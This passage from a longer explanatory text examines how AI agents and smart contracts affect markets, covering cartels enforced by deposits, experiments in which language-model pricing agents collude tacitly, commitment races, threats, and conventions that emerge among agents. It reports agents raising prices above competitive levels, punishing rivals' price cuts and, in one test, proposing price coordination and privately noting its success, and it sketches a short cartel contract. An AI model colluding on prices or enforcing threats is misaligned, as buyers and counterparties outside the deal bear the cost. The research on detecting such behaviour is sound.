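The fork was probably the best result available to the members, but it would be a poor way to correct mistakes in general because it depended on the size of the loss, a lucky delay and a popular cause. Two agents can do better by limiting the damage in advance. If the crate program can release no more than 10,000 dollars a week and holds each payment for two days, the retailer can lose at most 10,000 dollars before somebody has a chance to stop it. Only an arbitrator or both sides together should be able to stop payments, since a retailer that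 could do so alone might withhold money it owes the grower. A cap doesn't prevent losses from a wrong term that takes 500 dollars at a time.

### A contract between sellers

The people who lost money in the DAO had at least chosen to join it. The prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of commitment can also describe two growers who each choose a high or a low price. They earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, that grower earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

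Without a contract, the growers undercut each other and buyers get cheap fruit. If a contract makes anyone who undercuts pay the other more than 2, both keep their prices high. The growers gain 4 between them, but suppose the buyers lose 6. The buyers lose more than the growers gain because some people stop buying fruit they would have enjoyed at the lower price. The contract works as intended, but it leaves growers and buyers together 2 worse off.

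The theorems in favour of contracts don't guard against this, because the total they maximise is the total for the players. Nor does a concern for others, if it extends only to the other players. With λ as the weight that Huang and colleagues put on the group's total, a prosocial grower whose rival charges the high price compares:

```
keep the price high:   3 + 6λ
undercut:              5 + 5λ

keeping it high wins when λ > 2
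```

Two growers with a λ of 3 could therefore run a cartel without a contract. If their designers had included the buyers in the total, it would be 6 − 6 = 0 with high prices and 2 with low prices, so it would reflect the cartel's harm to buyers.

Courts have so far made cartels fragile by refusing to enforce them. A grower who secretly undercuts the others can't be sued for breach. *Algorithmic collusion*, a review from 2021, points out that smart contracts could remove this weakness: *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes agreements that tie compliance to cryptocurrency payments, and that a court might struggle to prove if the blockchain were private. A cartel's program could be very short:

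```
each grower deposits 30,000 dollars
when the oracle reports a sale below 11 dollars a crate:
    pay the seller's deposit to the other grower
```

A cartel also has to notice cheating. When a grower's sales fall, the cause may be a rival's secret discount or a cold week that reduced demand for peaches. In *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (2019), the economists Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He show that a shared record can help sellers tell the two apart, because keeping the record requires sharing information about trade among those who keep it. Sellers can then sustain collusion that would otherwise fail. In the same model, buyers can also benefit, because a newcomer they don't yet trust can promise automatic compensation for a failed delivery and so compete with established sellers.

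Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, calls the two sides of the problem a "visibility effect" for the members of a cartel and an "opacity effect" for outsiders, including the authorities. In one of his invented examples, three furniture firms collude without a smart contract. They agree on where to buy their materials, check one another's purchases on a public blockchain that tracks production, and meet every month in a restaurant.

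These arguments are about what could happen. Cong and He propose separating the sellers who use a blockchain from whoever maintains its records. That could work for a marketplace with a regulator, but two growers who want a cartel would choose their own record-keeper. An agent could also refuse any contract with a competitor if the contract penalises low prices to outsiders. This would rule out the program above, though perhaps not one that described the deposit as a joint marketing fee.

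### Collusion without a contract

Sellers may also keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. Most countries ban price-fixing agreements between competitors, but merely watching a rival's price and matching it is usually lawful.

The best-known experiment with language models is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents that could not communicate set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and included nothing about cooperating or avoiding competition.

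In 42 runs, prices generally settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that profit came first, and another mentioned that a lower price usually increases sales. Agents given the first version charged more and earned close to what a monopolist would, although when asked, they said that lower prices increase sales. A manager could write either version without thinking of collusion.

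Fish and colleagues then looked for a cause. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes, only 239 mentioned a price war, but most of those expressed a wish to avoid one. When they rewound a run and replaced an agent's notes with such a sentence, the agent set higher prices. In later tests, GPT-5.2 also priced above the competitive level.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would hold in less tidy markets. The sellers were agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted ones to maximise it over a short period.

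| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on prices | 7% |
| Two patient, on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

If the competitive price of fruit were 9 dollars a crate, a 22 per cent increase would add nearly 24,000 dollars to a retailer's bill for 12,000 crates. The problem almost disappears with five sellers. Using models of different sizes did not protect buyers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

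High prices don't prove that anyone would punish a seller for cutting them. To test for this, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compare its rival's next move with the rival's move in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63, a rival that enforces a cartel should cut its own price enough to make the first cut unprofitable. A rival that cares only about this period's profit would also lower its price somewhat, so Tran and Yu count only the part of the cut that exceeds that response.

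Of nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals, and just two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Many of the others charged high prices out of habit or error. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, priced so far above the monopoly level that it earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit.

A copy of that small model trained against a rival that matched its last price learned to keep prices high, but never learned to punish price cuts. Copies trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs this was enough to deter a 10 per cent cut. The two types earned the same high profits when each was paired with itself, so nobody could have told them apart by their prices.

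Keppo and colleagues think it matters less whether agents misread the market or punish each other's discounts, since buyers pay the high price either way. The harm is the same, but the remedies differ, because agents that misread the market need correcting, while a pair that punishes discounts needs breaking up. Tran and Yu's test also has a practical limit, because an authority can run it only if it can copy the agents.

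In other experiments, agents came closer to making a deal. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them, each focusing on different products. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending machine, proposed to rival agents that they all charge the same prices. It later noted privately that "my pricing coordination worked".

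There is less evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite research in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Keppo and colleagues cite a study in which pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors used it. Neither result isolates the effect of agents built on language models, and firms might raise margins for other reasons.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) addresses two objections to acting on such evidence. The first is that the simulated markets are artificial, with few sellers and stable conditions. Keppo and colleagues' results give this objection some support. The second is that human managers may lawfully follow a competitor's price, so the law shouldn't hold software to a stricter standard. The paper calls this comparison with human managers a category error and proposes requiring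 certification before agents make market decisions. Certification based on prices alone would miss the difference that Tran and Yu found. It would also have to cover agents in combination as well as individually.

Five sellers who can't keep prices high just by watching each other might do so with a signed contract backed by deposits, provided that all five sign. But the contract would be an agreement of the kind competition law forbids, and it might leave a permanent record. The sellers also couldn't escape liability by blaming their agents. Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

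Measures to prevent collusion can conflict with measures to enforce norms. Keppo and colleagues found that agents on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but sellers profit from leaving such instructions out. The researchers also favour limits on sharing price data, the practice at issue in a US case against the rental software company RealPage. But a growers' market that enforces norms needs shared records of how traders behave. It could publish who kept a flood penalty and leave out what anyone charged.

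### Threats and the race to commit

An agent can also bind itself in order to bully the other side into accepting a worse deal. Suppose the retailer's agent locks up 50,000 dollars, which it will lose if it pays the grower more than 8.50 dollars a crate. The deal is worth at most 48,000 dollars to the retailer, so paying more would lose it money overall. If the grower's agent learns of this, it does best to accept 8.50, because a gain of 50 cents a crate is better than none.

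The grower's agent could do the same with a floor of 11.50. The table shows each side's gain per crate, the grower's first.

| | Retailer stays flexible | Retailer commits to 8.50 at most |
|---|---|---|
| **Grower stays flexible** | 2.00, 2.00 | 0.50, 3.50 |
| **Grower commits to 11.50 at least** | 3.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |

Whoever commits first wins, so both have a reason to hurry. If neither can see what the other has done, the game has an equilibrium in which each commits with a probability p that makes the two choices equally good:

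```
stay flexible:   2(1 - p) + 0.5p
commit:          3.5(1 - p)

equal when p = 0.75
```

In 56 per cent of negotiations, both then commit and the fruit goes unsold. Each side gains about 88 cents a crate on average, when it could have had 2 dollars.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of bargaining tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) considers artificial agents that can commit very early. An agent that takes time to learn about the river road, or about the other side's costs, may find that its counterparty has already committed. To avoid this, it binds itself before it knows whether the terms make sense. Software agents can commit faster than human negotiators, and escrow makes their commitments harder to take back.

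A threat goes further, because it makes the other side worse off than if the two had never met. For example, a buyer could use a program that will spend 5,000 dollars on false complaints about the grower's fruit unless the grower accepts 8.10 a crate. Ordinarily the grower could call the bluff, because the buyer gains nothing by spending the money once the grower has refused. But the buyer can't change its mind once the program has started.

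If the grower gives in, the buyer saves 22,800 dollars compared with a price of 10. Let q be the share of growers who give in to such threats:

```
the threat pays when
22,800q > 5,000(1 - q),   so q > 0.18
```

Buyers lose money by making threats if fewer than about one grower in five gives in. Agents could therefore deter threats by adopting and announcing a policy of never giving in. But refusing costs the individual grower a lot and mostly protects other growers, so it needs the support of a norm. Agents would also need to distinguish threats from hard bargains such as "8.10 or no deal", which a grower can decline without being harmed.

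A simpler protection is to let either side veto a contract. A platform that carries out only penalties both parties have signed would block both the false complaints and the retailer's 50,000-dollar deposit. A determined buyer could still use a public blockchain, which accepts programs from anyone.

Most of this is theory. Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi came closest to a demonstration in *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), where they designed smart contracts that could pay for crimes such as leaking secrets, without the criminals having to trust each other. During the DAO affair, someone who said he represented the attackers told CryptoCoinsNews that a smart contract would share 1 million ether and 100 bitcoin among miners who opposed an early plan to freeze the stolen money. This was a bribe rather than a threat, and may have been a bluff, but a binding contract can make either one credible,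 and the miners would not have had to trust the thief to pay them.

### Conventions of the agents' own

Agents that deal mostly with each other may develop habits that no person chose. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025). In each round, two agents paired at random from a group each picked a letter from a list, gaining points if their letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

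The groups nonetheless settled on a single letter. Some letters won more often than others, even where agents tested alone showed no preference between them, because a slight tendency in how agents reacted to successes and failures built up over many encounters. This effect, called collective bias, means that testing each agent separately can miss what the group will do. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always picked a different letter. With enough of them, the whole group switched, and the number needed depended on the model and on the letter already in use.

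The same could happen to an ambiguous contract term. Buyers' and growers' agents have to agree on whether "days late" includes weekends, and either reading works as long as both sides use it. If agents across a region gradually started counting weekends, growers would pay larger penalties, even though nobody had decided to change the custom. A large buyer with thousands of identical agents could deliberately shift the convention in its favour.

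The experiment supports this only in part. The letters had no meaning, both agents had the goal of matching, and neither had a principal who would lose money by it. A grower's agent with information about what weekends cost would have a reason to resist. The models, several versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also out of date. The warning about testing still applies. A firm that wants to know whether its agents will respect a trade's customs should let many of them deal with one another and with other firms' agents, then examine the terms they agree on. Where a custom exists, as in the valley, naming it in the contract would leave less room for drift.

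### Terms that last and spread

Suppose the retailer and the grower sign a ten-year contract instead of a twelve-week one. In the third year a picker collapses in the heat, and people in the valley come to regard picking above 35 degrees as unacceptable. If the grower follows the new norm and delivers late in hot weeks, the program still deducts 500 dollars for each late day. These deductions continue until the contract ends, unless the retailer agrees to change it.

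Letting the contract expire each season could remedy this, but it would expose a grower who has planted a variety that only this retailer wants. Fruit trees take years to bear, so the grower couldn't switch varieties quickly, and the retailer could demand worse terms at every renewal. The two sides could instead fix the price formula for ten years and reopen the terms on working conditions every year, with an arbitrator to decide if they disagree.

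Permanent records can also be good for everyone who signs. Weng and Yang (2023), in *The Blockchain Surplus*, model a business that serves a series of short-term customers who can't see how hard it works. Ordinary contracts treat each customer separately, but an unalterable record lets the terms with one customer depend on how the business did with earlier ones, which gives it better incentives and spreads its risks. In some markets the business could not survive without such a record. But the gain comes from keeping the history fixed, and the parties can do that while leaving future terms open to revision.

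Copying a contract makes any error in its terms much more expensive. In this example, any newly written contract has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that costs the grower 3,000 dollars in a flood. The table compares forty separately written contracts with forty copies of one template after a flood across the whole valley.

| | Written separately | Copied from one template |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 6,000 | 6,000 |
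| Usual result | About two growers lose 3,000 each | Nobody loses anything |
| Worst realistic result | Perhaps six or seven growers lose 3,000 each | All forty lose 3,000 each |

Six unlucky growers might borrow from their neighbours. If all forty lose money in the same week, there is nobody to borrow from.

This has already happened with smart contracts. A member who fled The DAO for a child fund found the same fault there, because both ran the same code. A worse case followed in November 2017, when a user took control of a program from the company Parity that many digital wallets relied on, and destroyed it. According to Parity's account, *A Postmortem on the Parity Multi-Sig Library Self-Destruct* (2017), this froze about 514,000 ether in 587 wallets, worth roughly 150 million dollars. Ethereum's users never adopted a fork to release it.

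Agents could produce a similar concentration without copying a template. If most of them run on a few language models, they may write similar clauses and overlook the same events. For contracts, this is still a conjecture.

A shared template is also cheaper to review than separate contracts. Forty growers can split a 4,000-dollar review and pay 100 dollars each, instead of each paying 4,000 dollars to review a different contract. They could try the template on two or three small deals for a season before the rest of them adopt it. They could also include a way to correct every copy, but whoever controls the corrections could then change all forty contracts at once, so no change should take effect until the growers have had time to read it and leave the contract.

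### Harms and benefits

These harms have to be weighed against the benefits of cheap, reliable agreements, which include contracts written for each small grower and protection from counterparties like those in ContractSim that kept the last payment. The harms call for different amounts of caution. Faulty code has cost people very large sums, so caps, delays and reviews make sense even though they slow every deal down. A two-day delay is reasonable for a weekly payment of 10,000 dollars, but not for a purchase of a few cents, where the parties can accept the occasional loss.

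Collusion is different because cartels don't benefit outsiders in any way that could justify the harm. Most of the evidence that language models set prices too high comes from simulations. But a ban on contracts that punish discounts would barely burden honest traders, so there is little reason to wait for proof from real markets. The same reasoning supports banning programs that carry out one-sided threats, even though there are no known cases. Conventions among agents are harmless in most trades and useful in many, so monitoring them seems enough for now.

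Before signing, an agent can ask where its principal's gain comes from. When a grower who values fruit at 8 dollars sells it to a retailer who values it at 12, both can gain because the fruit goes to someone who values it more. When two growers promise each other not to sell below 11 dollars, no extra fruit reaches anyone, and their whole gain comes from buyers who had no part in the contract.
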